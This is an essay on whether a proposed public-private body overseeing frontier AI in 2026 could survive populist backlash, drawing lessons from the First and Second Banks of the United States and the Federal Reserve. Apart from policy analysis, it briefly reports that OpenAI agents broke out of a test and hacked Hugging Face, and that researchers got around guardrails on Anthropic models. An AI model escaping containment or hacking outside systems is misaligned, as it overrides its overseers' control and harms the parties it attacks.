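# Can a public-private body overseeing frontier AI survive populist backlash? Lessons from the Banks of the United States and the Federal Reserve

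## The AI oversight body now proposed, and what survival means

A public-private body does public work under a law or charter, while private parties own, fund or run part of it. The United States has created such bodies since the 1790s, first in banking and much later in securities, futures trading and the electric grid. In 2026, AI companies, policy writers and officials in the Trump administration proposed another to test and oversee frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a handful of companies build.

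Such a body could work in its first year and still not last. Public-private bodies are especially exposed to populist backlash, in which a political movement sets ordinary people against an elite and treats an institution as that elite's tool. A regulator that rich technology companies pay for and help to run invites that charge, and the same charge brought down earlier American hybrids.

### The restrictions of mid-2026

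At the start of June 2026, federal policy on frontier models was voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2 as a framework under which developers could submit models to federal agencies for a national security assessment. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

Within weeks the Commerce Department imposed something close to licensing through export controls. After researchers found ways around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the department sent the company an "is-informed" letter. The department uses such letters to impose a new export licence requirement on one exporter for a particular item, without public rulemaking. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.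 The government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best systems, and the company temporarily switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access as an export even inside the country, which probably explains why a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown. OpenAI then made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model.

Both companies objected that the measures were out of proportion to the safety problems officials had found, according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal reprinted in July. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar and still advised Trump, complained about approvals in general. When the Chinese startup Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American ones, he blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots". Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for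 Frontier AI* that the government had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations. He concludes that neither side thought the improvised approach was working. Thomas advocates a replacement, but Bloomberg's sources gave a similar account, saying that officials had sped up work on a clearer system, partly because the Chinese release had set off a sell-off in AI stocks.

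The case against giving the job to an ordinary federal agency rests largely on pay and access. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The companies also hold the models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that outside evaluators get access to them at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. But the government has things no company can buy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing. And only a government can force an unwilling company to comply. A hybrid is an attempt to combine the companies' pay and access with the government's resources and legal power.

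Thomas concedes that Congress could give a direct regulator the same freedom to hire and to charge fees, but notes that it never has, whereas it has given both freedoms to supervised industry bodies several times. This argument from precedent is decent, though it leaves open how tough the resulting regulator would be. Steele (2026), however, concludes from the same financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

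### How a self-regulatory organization works

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. The example nearly everyone in this debate has in mind is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, supervises FINRA.

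A brokerage that wants to do business with the public has to join FINRA, which the industry funds. FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board adopts it, but the rule isn't binding until the SEC approves it, partly because the Constitution bars private parties from wielding government power unless a public agency has the final say. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, though Thomas says it seldom edits them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' books, and if they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm or expel it. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

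The private body does nearly all of the daily work, and the public agency can intervene when a rule is made or when a firm contests a penalty. The agency's power to intervene varies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises the SRO that sets reliability standards for the electric grid, can order the SRO to propose a standard on a particular issue, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor. He would give an AI supervisor more power, letting it demand a rule by a statutory deadline and write its own if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one. Without that threat, he argues, an SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

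### Who proposed what

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, first suggested an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. In his July article, he proposes compulsory membership for anyone with a model trained on 10<sup>26</sup> or more floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps done in training), a threshold that only a handful of models reach. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would get no vote. The SRO's staff would test models before deployment, including models that a developer uses only in-house, and would audit how companies train and monitor them. Thomas would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models, to serve as supervisor. CAISI would control and revise the membership threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit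 themselves.

The full scheme needs a statute. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the standards.

In June Google published a framework that adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with a personal essay calling for a standards body with independent technical experts on its board. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis wanted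 the body running by the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the plan.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it. Its backers hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven hacking and AI companies tired of surprises, and both industries would help set the standards. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

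OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, which came well before Altman praised Hassabis, took a different approach. It asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it and, once CAISI had the capacity, require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release. That decision would stay with the developer, which would have to publish the findings and how it had responded. OpenAI also asked Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. The result would be a government agency with private auditors alongside it, much less of a public-private hybrid than the other proposals.

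| Proposal | Supervisor | Funding | Powers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for comparison | SEC | Industry | Writes rules, inspects, fines, expels | Yes |
| Thomas's SRO | An enlarged CAISI | Levy on computing providers | Writes rules, tests before deployment, audits, imposes lighter sanctions | Yes, above a size threshold |
| Google's FARO | Federal agency, as for FINRA | As for FINRA | FINRA-style rules, reaching foreign models too | As for FINRA |
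| Hassabis's standards body | Federal government | Industry | Tests models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US deployment |
| Bessent plan | SEC | Not settled | Vets model safety; details not settled | Not settled |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None; CAISI answers to a Cabinet official | Congress | Evaluates and recommends, cannot block a release | No members, but evaluation compulsory for top models |

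Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought choosing the body's form was the easier part, and they wanted answers to questions that brokerage regulation hardly raises. An AI evaluator would routinely produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, which no FINRA inspection has ever done, and this would make it a prime target for spies. There is also no settled science yet of what to measure.

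Congress worked mostly on duties for developers. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group separately objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte made more progress with a narrower bill to write CAISI into law and authorize money for it, which a House Science panel advanced on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal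 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

On July 23 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, again with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

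### Where the plans stood by December 2026

The Bessent plan got as far as a draft executive order. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft calling for an SRO for frontier developers, and reported that the order had stalled. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, repeated the news on August 28 but attributed it to others' reporting, so it adds little confirmation. As of early December, there was no public sign that Trump had signed the order or that anyone had formally withdrawn it.

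The events of September make the proposed body more likely to be quietly dropped than delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down and asking for government support to make safety standards binding. Days later, Trump attacked him and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Bessent's tone had also changed. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him refusing to let the government become a "liability shield" for companies whose own staff talked of extinction, and saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to." His account of what the industry wanted was incomplete, since at least one lab, OpenAI, had said in June that it opposed blanket safe harbours from liability.

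On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (ABC 10 News, 2026) mentions reviews by both outsiders and the companies themselves. Trump spoke that day of "tremendous self-regulation" and named the Justice Department and the FBI as the backstop for wrongdoing (Prokerala, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves companies to regulate themselves without a supervising agency that could rewrite a weak rule, and a company can decline to sign.

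In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* calls it a White House body and cites critics who doubted it was the answer. CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to an Associated Press report that PBS News carried in November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

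The bills did not move much faster. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted rules on containing models, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two days after that article, Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately, which suggests that the leaders were not acting (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December, there was no sign that the FRONTIER Act or the CAISI bill had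 become law. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill still pending then has to start over.

The proposed oversight body does not exist yet. So far there is a set of designs, a voluntary accord and one small government unit. Asking now how long the body would last is awkward but useful, because a charter is much easier to change before anyone has signed it.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest ways for an oversight body to end are repeal and expiry. Congress can pass a law abolishing it, or the founding law can contain a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Repeal is harder for opponents, who must win a vote in both chambers and then get the president's signature or override a veto. With a sunset clause, they only need to block renewal. A body that rests on an executive order, as in the Bessent draft, is easier still to end, because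 the next president can revoke the order without Congress.

Opponents can disable an oversight body without repealing the law behind it. They can cut its funding, let staff leave without replacing them, leave board seats empty or narrow its mandate. OpenAI's blueprint includes a reasonable clause, meant to protect companies from a slow bureaucracy, that could easily help them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. An administration that wanted no evaluations would only have to deny CAISI the evaluators it needs, and developers could release every model unevaluated once the deadline passed.

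In industry capture, the companies under oversight steer the overseer toward their own interests. They can do this without bribery, by supplying the money, the experts and most of the information until the body comes to share their idea of a reasonable rule. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

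Political capture occurs when those in office steer the body for their own ends. A president could use it to punish a company he dislikes, or to approve a favoured one without proper scrutiny. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites the president's own words as a reason to prefer independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas, too, trusts the SRO's private board because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House is an early warning of political capture because it provides a channel for pressure, but nobody has shown that it changed a test result.

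Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. Industry money protects a body from a hostile Congress but makes it depend on the companies. A strong public supervisor can check the companies but gives the president a way to influence the body.

A body can also survive in name but stop doing its job. An AI regulator in 2040 might have a headquarters, a full board and an annual report, yet test only what the companies choose to send it and not have delivered an unwelcome finding in ten years. Conversely, the work can continue under a new name or in another department. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and has since changed its name again. If Congress abolished it tomorrow but moved its evaluators and their access to another department, little of value would be lost. The better test of survival is whether the body can still reach a conclusion that a powerful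 company or the president dislikes, and whether that conclusion has any effect.

### The three banks

- **1791:** Congress charters the First Bank of the United States for twenty years.
- **1811:** Congress declines to renew the charter, and the First Bank closes.
- **1816:** Congress charters the Second Bank of the United States, again for twenty years.
- **1832–1836:** President Andrew Jackson vetoes an early renewal and moves the government's deposits to other banks; the charter runs out.
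- **1913:** Congress creates the Federal Reserve, whose regional banks also begin with twenty-year charters; in 1927 Congress removes the limit.

These cases are useful because the institutions were similar in design but ended differently. Each did public work with private shareholders, in a technical field most voters found obscure, and each was accused of serving a moneyed elite. Two of them ended within a generation, while the Federal Reserve has lasted more than a century under the same Constitution, so differences in how Congress designed them may explain part of why their fates differed. Their troubles also differed. The First Bank ended almost entirely because its charter ran out. Jackson had begun disabling the Second Bank years before its charter ended, and the fights over the Federal Reserve have mostly been about who controls it. Three cases cannot prove a rule, and a bank holds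 deposits and makes loans, which gives it friends and enemies that a testing laboratory would not have. But these cases show how each part of such a body fared under real political attack, which no proposal from 2026 has yet faced.

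## Charters that expire: the end of the First Bank in 1811

The First Bank of the United States closed when its charter expired on March 4, 1811. Congress passed no law abolishing it and came within a vote or two of renewing the charter. The Bank was profitable at the time, and the Treasury still relied on it.

### A private board by design

Congress chartered the Bank in an Act that President Washington signed on February 25, 1791. The Act set the capital at $10 million, in 25,000 shares of $400 each, and let the president buy up to $2 million in shares for the government. Private buyers paid a quarter of the price in gold and silver and the rest in government bonds. The Bank could take deposits, lend at up to 6 per cent and issue notes, which the government had to accept in payment. Congress also promised not to charter another bank while this one lasted.

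Stockholders elected all twenty-five directors every year. Bryan and Champ (2002), in *Fear and Loathing of Central Banks in America*, write that the federal government appointed them, but the Act gave it no such power, and Davies (2008), in *The "Monster" of Chestnut Street*, also writes that stockholders chose the whole board. Votes rose more slowly than shares. Two shares carried one vote, a hundred carried twenty, and nobody could cast more than thirty, which took 200 shares. This ceiling applied to any person or "body politic", so the government's full 5,000 shares, a fifth of the Bank, would have carried no more votes than a merchant's 200.

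Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, designed the Bank and wanted the government kept off its board. In his *Report on a National Bank* (1790), he argued that the public would trust the Bank only if private interest guided its managers. A government short of money would press the Bank to lend too much, and he thought it would be "little less than a miracle" if a government that controlled the Bank's credit never abused it. Even the suspicion of such pressure would damage the Bank, most of all in an emergency. The government could own shares and inspect the general accounts, but it should not direct the business. Hamilton had changed his position since 1781, when his plan had Congress choosing four of twelve directors, according to Holdsworth and Dewey's *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (1910).

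Hamilton relied partly on charter renewal to keep the private directors in line. He reasoned that directors who needed the government's consent to keep the Bank open would avoid giving it a reason to refuse. His draft tied the charter's length to the repayment of the public debt in the Bank's capital, but Congress substituted a fixed term of twenty years. His argument assumes that politicians would judge the Bank by its conduct when the charter came up for renewal.

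James Madison, then a congressman from Virginia, opposed the Bank because he believed the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a corporation. The House passed the bill by 39 to 20, and the National Park Service's *Establishing the First Bank* counts 33 northerners among the 39, with almost all the opponents from the South. In the Senate, motions to cut the term to seven years or extend it to 1815 both failed. The Senate also voted down a clause reserving the right to abolish the Bank after 1802, which suggests that senators saw the charter as a bargain Congress could not simply revoke. If so, the fixed term protected the Bank for twenty years, after which it needed Congress to renew its charter. A seven-year charter would have come up for renewal in 1798, when the Federalists who had created the Bank still held power, but the twenty-year charter came up under their opponents.

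### The renewal fight

Those opponents, the Republicans of Thomas Jefferson (a different party from today's), took office in 1801. In 1803 Jefferson told his Treasury secretary, Albert Gallatin, that the Bank was among the institutions most hostile to the Constitution. Gallatin replied that banks were "completely in our power" if they became dangerous, and he persuaded Jefferson to sign a law that let the Bank open a branch in New Orleans. The government also sold its shares in the Bank, at a profit of more than $650,000. So a party that had called the Bank unconstitutional controlled the presidency and Congress for a decade and let it keep operating. The party may have felt bound by the charter, or been content to wait for it to expire in 1811, but until then it never had to take a position on whether the Bank should continue.

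The stockholders asked for a new charter in 1808, three years early. Gallatin supported them in a report the following March, arguing that the Bank kept public money safe, moved it quickly around the country, helped to collect customs duties and could lend in an emergency. He also proposed changes that would have won the Bank more support. Its capital would triple to $30 million, with half of the new total open to the states, and the federal and state governments would each appoint some directors. A House bill of April 1810 would also have required the Bank to pay the government $1.25 million for renewal. Members debated it in committee on April 13 and took it no further. The stockholders petitioned again in December, less than three months before the charter expired.

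Those who had objected to the Bank on constitutional grounds still did. In January 1811 Virginia's legislature instructed its senators to oppose renewal, arguing that Congress had no power to extend the charter because it had had none to grant it. Holdsworth and Dewey record resolutions against the Bank from the legislatures of Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Maryland too. These resolutions had some influence because state legislatures then chose senators. The states also had money at stake, since many now charged banks for their charters.

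Many House members who opposed a national bank were willing to charter a local one. On February 11 the House voted 70 to 35 to charter the Farmers' Bank of Alexandria, according to Voteview's roll-call entry *11th Congress > House > Vote 226*. A strict reader of the Constitution could oppose a national bank and still support this one, because Alexandria then lay in the District of Columbia, where Congress has the powers of a state legislature.

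Historians disagree about whether state banks opposed renewing the Bank's charter. According to the ABA Banking Journal, they lobbied against a rival that could discipline them by refusing their notes. But Holdsworth and Dewey found that banks generally favoured renewal, and they cite petitions from the Bank of New York and from four state banks in Philadelphia, which feared the shock of a sudden liquidation. Gallatin later recalled that jealous rivals opposed the Bank, but only in a few cities, which reconciles the two accounts fairly well. Samuel Smith of Maryland, one of the Bank's fiercest critics in the Senate, was a director of a state bank in Baltimore.

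The Bank was also attacked for its foreign ownership. In the Treasury Department's *Bank of the United States*, a January 1811 report to the House, Gallatin put foreigners' share of the stock at nearly three quarters. With Britain and the United States drifting towards war, newspapers called the Bank a British tool. Hamilton had worried from the start about foreign influence on a national bank's directors, and the charter gave foreign owners little control, since only American citizens could be directors and stockholders living abroad could not vote by proxy. Some of the foreign stock had come from the government itself, which had sold shares to the London banker Sir Francis Baring. Gallatin pointed out that closing the Bank would send about $7.2 million of capital abroad at once, while renewal would send only the yearly dividends. The argument was financially sound, but making it meant conceding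 that foreigners owned most of the Bank. The law entitled Gallatin only to general accounts, and he had to tell the House that, with very few exceptions, he did not know who the directors were.

William Crawford of Georgia led the Bank's defense in the Senate, and nearly all the Federalists supported the Bank. Philadelphia's merchants sent a delegation to Washington, and so did the city's manufacturers and mechanics. The delegates from the second group all belonged to Jefferson's party, and they testified that the Bank had treated them fairly. Madison, by now president, had come to think twenty years of practice had settled the constitutional question. He made this view known but did not campaign for it.

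On January 24 the House voted 65 to 64 to postpone the renewal bill indefinitely. The Senate then took up its own bill. On February 20 it split 17 to 17 on a motion to gut that bill, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank. Clinton had opposed the Constitution for giving the federal government too much power, and he had tried to take the presidency from Madison in 1808. Hatfield (1997), in *George Clinton (1805-1812)*, quotes a senator who had already dismissed him as feeble in 1805. After the vote, the stockholders asked for a short extension to wind up their affairs, but committees of both houses recommended refusing it. The Senate committee feared that the Bank would use any extra time to campaign for a full renewal.

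### Why a good record did not save it

Bryan and Champ conclude that the Bank's charter lapsed because of unease about its existence rather than anything it had done. The debates mostly support this. A member who believed that Congress had no power to charter a bank could admit that the Bank was well run and still vote against renewal. Hamilton's incentive works only against charges that an institution can answer by behaving well, and good behavior does not answer the charge that it should not exist. The partisan charge was nearly as hard to answer. The first boards had included leading Federalists, some of them members of Congress, and because stockholders elected the board, the Republicans had no seats to fill after they won national power.

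The Bank's usefulness also made it look dangerous. Its stockholders warned Congress that closing it would mean falling property values and stagnant trade, and opponents took this as a threat. When the 1810 bill stalled, the Bank began to call in loans, as any bank facing closure within a year might. Other Philadelphia banks followed, and borrowers suffered. Holdsworth and Dewey quote a petition from Pittsburgh accusing the Bank of "studied pressure" to win allies, while the publisher Mathew Carey, who defended the Bank, attributed the shortage of money to other causes. The Bank did agree with the state banks to resume lending, but by then its opponents had already taken a prudent winding-down for blackmail.

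It is impossible to say which of these objections was decisive, because the House divided by a single vote and the Senate tied. Anything that swayed one vote was enough to defeat renewal, including Clinton's personal grudge.

The harm from closing the bank appeared during the War of 1812, when the Treasury had to borrow from many small banks. Most of those outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin in 1814. Davies cites a congressman's report that year that the government could not pay its stationery bill. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, five years after the first one closed, with Madison's support.

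### The arithmetic of renewal

The votes of 1811 show how much easier it is to block a renewal than to pass a repeal. If the First Bank's charter had been permanent and every member who voted against renewal had voted for repeal, the repeal bill would have passed each chamber by one vote and gone to Madison, who favoured the Bank. The Bank would probably have survived, because its opponents were far short of the two thirds they needed to override a veto.

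To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support an institution with probability 0.9, independently of one another. If its charter has an expiry date, all three must support renewal, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.73. If its charter is permanent, it is abolished only if all three oppose it, which has a probability of 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand. The real gap is smaller, because one party often wins all three.

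Shorter charters are riskier because they require more renewal votes. Suppose each renewal succeeds with probability 0.7. A body that Congress must renew every nine years faces votes in years 9, 18, 27 and 36, so its probability of surviving past year 36 is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.24. A body with a twenty-year charter faces only one vote in that time, so its probability is 0.7. To match that, the nine-year body would need a probability of about 0.91 of winning each vote. A permanent body with a 1 per cent risk of repeal each year would also have a probability of about 0.7 of surviving past year 36.

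This model's weak point is the constant 0.7. A body may gain supporters as it ages, making its second renewal easier than its first. It may also make enemies, and one bad year just before a deadline can outweigh fifteen good years.

### What sunsets are for, and how three have worked

There are respectable arguments for sunset clauses. Congress rarely revisits a law that has no expiration date, and a deadline forces it to. Jefferson made an argument from consent, writing to Madison in 1789 that every law naturally expires after nineteen years because one generation has no right to bind the next. A deadline also gives legislators a chance to correct mistakes, which matters for AI because nobody yet agrees on what an evaluator should measure. A less noticed advantage is that wavering members will vote for a temporary law when they would reject a permanent one.

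The First Bank is poor evidence for using an expiring charter to force a review. Gallatin gave Congress a careful report that proposed sensible reforms, but Congress adopted none of them. Members who wanted a different bank could vote against renewal along with those who wanted no bank at all, and the charter lapsed without a replacement.

The Federal Reserve began with the same weakness, since the twenty-year charters of its regional banks would have run out in 1934. In February 1927 Congress removed the limit in the McFadden Act, a law mainly about branch banking, and let the regional banks continue unless Congress dissolved them. The timing was lucky, because roughly 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the Federal Reserve would have had to seek renewal just afterwards. Congress might well have granted it, since it went on to strengthen the Federal Reserve in 1935, but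 the request would have come when the system's reputation was at its lowest. Even without an expiry date, the crisis led Congress to rewrite the system substantially in 1933 and 1935, and the Federal Reserve kept operating during the debate.

The Export-Import Bank is mixed evidence for sunsets, because its lending authority lapsed against the wishes of most members of Congress, but Congress later restored it. The bank is a federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods and insures exporters against not being paid. Congress had renewed its charter routinely for decades. In 2015 conservative Republicans attacked it as corporate welfare for Boeing and other large exporters, and on June 30 its authority to make new loans lapsed, leaving it able to do little but manage its old ones. In July the Senate voted 64 to 29 to attach a renewal to a highway bill, but Jeb Hensarling, who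 chaired the responsible House committee, would not send a renewal bill to the floor. Supporters had to use a discharge petition, a rarely successful procedure by which 218 members can force a vote. The House passed the renewal 313 to 118 in October, and it became law in December.

An agency with a sunset clause therefore needs more than majority support to survive. The clause also gives power to whoever controls the legislative calendar, and here one committee chairman held up the renewal of an agency that nearly three quarters of the House supported. The fight did lead to some corrective changes in the renewal, which lowered the agency's lending limit, raised its target for small-business lending and created a chief risk officer. It is debatable whether those changes justified closing a lender for five months. Closing an evaluator of frontier AI would do more harm, because companies would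 release new models during the gap and some of the evaluator's engineers would take other jobs.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for AI regulation published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a sunset. A government regulator would set binding safety standards and examine the largest developers, and accredited private verifiers might later take over some of the examinations. The regime would end nine years after enactment unless Congress reauthorized it. Staggered reviews in the later years would cover how well each function was working, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on each one before the deadline.

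The reviews are an improvement on 1811, when legislators argued mainly about the Constitution. But the expiry clause fits poorly with the rest of the plan. ARI would forbid the regulator to let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle or to drop any category of risk named in the law. It describes the government's capacity to examine models as permanent. If Congress failed to act in the ninth year, all of this would end. The regulator would also lack the protection that the First Bank had for its twenty years, because Congress could repeal an ordinary regulatory law at any time. A law passed in 2027 would expire in 2036, a presidential election year like 1832, when Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal.

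The companies might support renewal, because under the plan, obeying the federal rules would also satisfy state rules that were equivalent or weaker, and developers would lose that convenience if the law lapsed. But they could also demand softer rules in exchange for their support. ARI could avoid much of this risk by keeping the scheduled reviews and dropping the expiry date, so that the regulator would stay in place if Congress did nothing. If the law can't pass without a sunset, a twenty-year term would be safer than a nine-year one, and the body's supporters should try to remove the expiry date early, while the body is still popular, as Congress did for the Federal Reserve in 1927.

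## How President Jackson ended the Second Bank

The Second Bank of the United States had almost four years left on its charter when President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in July 1832. Both houses of Congress had just voted to renew it, and most of Jackson's cabinet agreed with them. Jackson won re-election that autumn and within a year had stopped depositing the government's money in the Bank. The Bank therefore lost most of its public role well before its charter ran out.

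### A bigger bank with five public directors

The charter of 1816, *An Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States*, set the Second Bank's capital at $35 million, three and a half times that of the First Bank. The government took a fifth of the shares and private investors bought the rest. Private stockholders elected twenty of the twenty-five directors each year, and the president appointed the other five with the Senate's consent. The Bank paid $1.5 million for its privileges. In return, Congress pledged not to charter a competitor outside the District of Columbia before the charter expired on March 3, 1836.

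Congress tried to stop a clique from taking over the Bank. It kept the First Bank's limit of thirty votes per stockholder, barred foreigners from voting and made a quarter of the elected directors step down every year. But the rotation rule exempted the Bank's president, and stockholders living in the United States could vote by proxy. Nicholas Biddle, the Philadelphia financier who became president of the Bank in 1823, probably used proxies to gain control of more than 30 per cent of the stockholders' votes. That figure comes from the historian Stephen Campbell's *The Second Bank of the United States*, which adds that Biddle sat on all but one of the Bank's committees and chose the members who judged loan applications. The five public directors were supposed to protect the public's interest, but they could not outvote twenty colleagues, most of whom worked closely with Biddle.

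The Treasury secretary could demand a statement of the Bank's general accounts as often as once a week, and committees of Congress could inspect its books. If the president or Congress believed the Bank had broken its charter, either could ask a federal court to cancel the charter. Jackson never asked a court to do so, although he accused the Bank of serious abuses.

The Bank also had a power over state-chartered banks that Congress had never written down. Those banks issued most paper money, and each note was a promise to pay gold or silver coin on demand. People used the notes to pay customs duties and buy public land, so the Bank, which collected the government's revenue, received millions of dollars' worth every year. It could hold the notes or take them back to the banks that had issued them and ask for coin.

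Suppose a state bank has $100,000 of notes in circulation and $10,000 in coin, a reserve of one tenth. (Campbell says many state banks kept that much or less, while the Bank kept about a third.) If the Bank presents $5,000 of notes for payment, the state bank has $5,000 in coin left against $95,000 of notes. To restore its reserve to one tenth, it must reduce its notes to $50,000, mostly by calling in loans. So a demand for $5,000 forces it to withdraw another $45,000 from circulation. If the Bank holds the notes instead, the state bank can keep lending.

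In an 1826 letter that Davies quotes, Biddle described his aim as "a mild and gentle but efficient control" over the country's banks. He also lent to state banks that were short of coin, and historians credit those loans with preventing failures during the crash of 1825, which closed scores of banks in Britain. Biddle mostly did this useful work well, but a state bank that felt mistreated had nobody to appeal to, unlike a brokerage that FINRA fines today. Biddle once told Congress, apparently to reassure it, that most state banks existed by his Bank's forbearance, and Jackson repeated the remark as evidence of danger.

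### Enemies in the West and protection in court

The Bank had made many of its enemies before Biddle took over. Its first president, William Jones, lent freely to merchants and land speculators, and insiders at the Baltimore branch borrowed without collateral and cost the Bank $1.5 million. To avoid failing, the Bank began to call in loans. Langdon Cheves replaced Jones in 1819 and tightened credit further as the country sank into a depression.

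This probably saved the Bank, but it deepened the Panic of 1819, in which banks and businesses failed across the country. Western branches had lent heavily for land purchases, and they took the property of borrowers who could not repay. Davies quotes the economic historian Jane Knodell, who says the foreclosures "created some pretty permanent enemies for the Bank." The anger was reasonable, because the Bank had encouraged people to borrow and then taken their farms to protect itself from its own bad lending.

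State governments attacked the Bank too. In 1818 Maryland ordered every bank without a state charter to print its notes on taxed paper or pay $15,000 a year. James McCulloch, the cashier of the Baltimore branch and one of the insiders who had borrowed from it, issued notes on untaxed paper, and the state sued him for the penalties. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819, text on Justia), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could charter the Bank and that states could not tax its branches. States could still tax the Bank's land and buildings like anyone else's, as well as Bank shares held by their own citizens.

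McCulloch v. Maryland upheld the Bank's constitutionality and protected it from the states, but no court could order Congress to renew the charter or a president to sign the renewal. Chief Justice John Marshall also left the "degree of its necessity" for the legislature to judge. When Jackson vetoed the renewal, he used this to argue that Congress and the president, who shares in making laws, had to decide for themselves whether each of the Bank's powers was necessary.

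### Why Biddle applied four years early

In his first annual message, in December 1829, Jackson questioned the Bank's constitutionality and falsely claimed that it had failed to provide a sound currency. Yet he did not seem set on destroying it. He told Biddle that he disliked it no more than any other bank, according to American Heritage's *Old Hickory vs. Nicholas Biddle and the Second Bank* (2025), and he suggested turning it into an arm of the Treasury.

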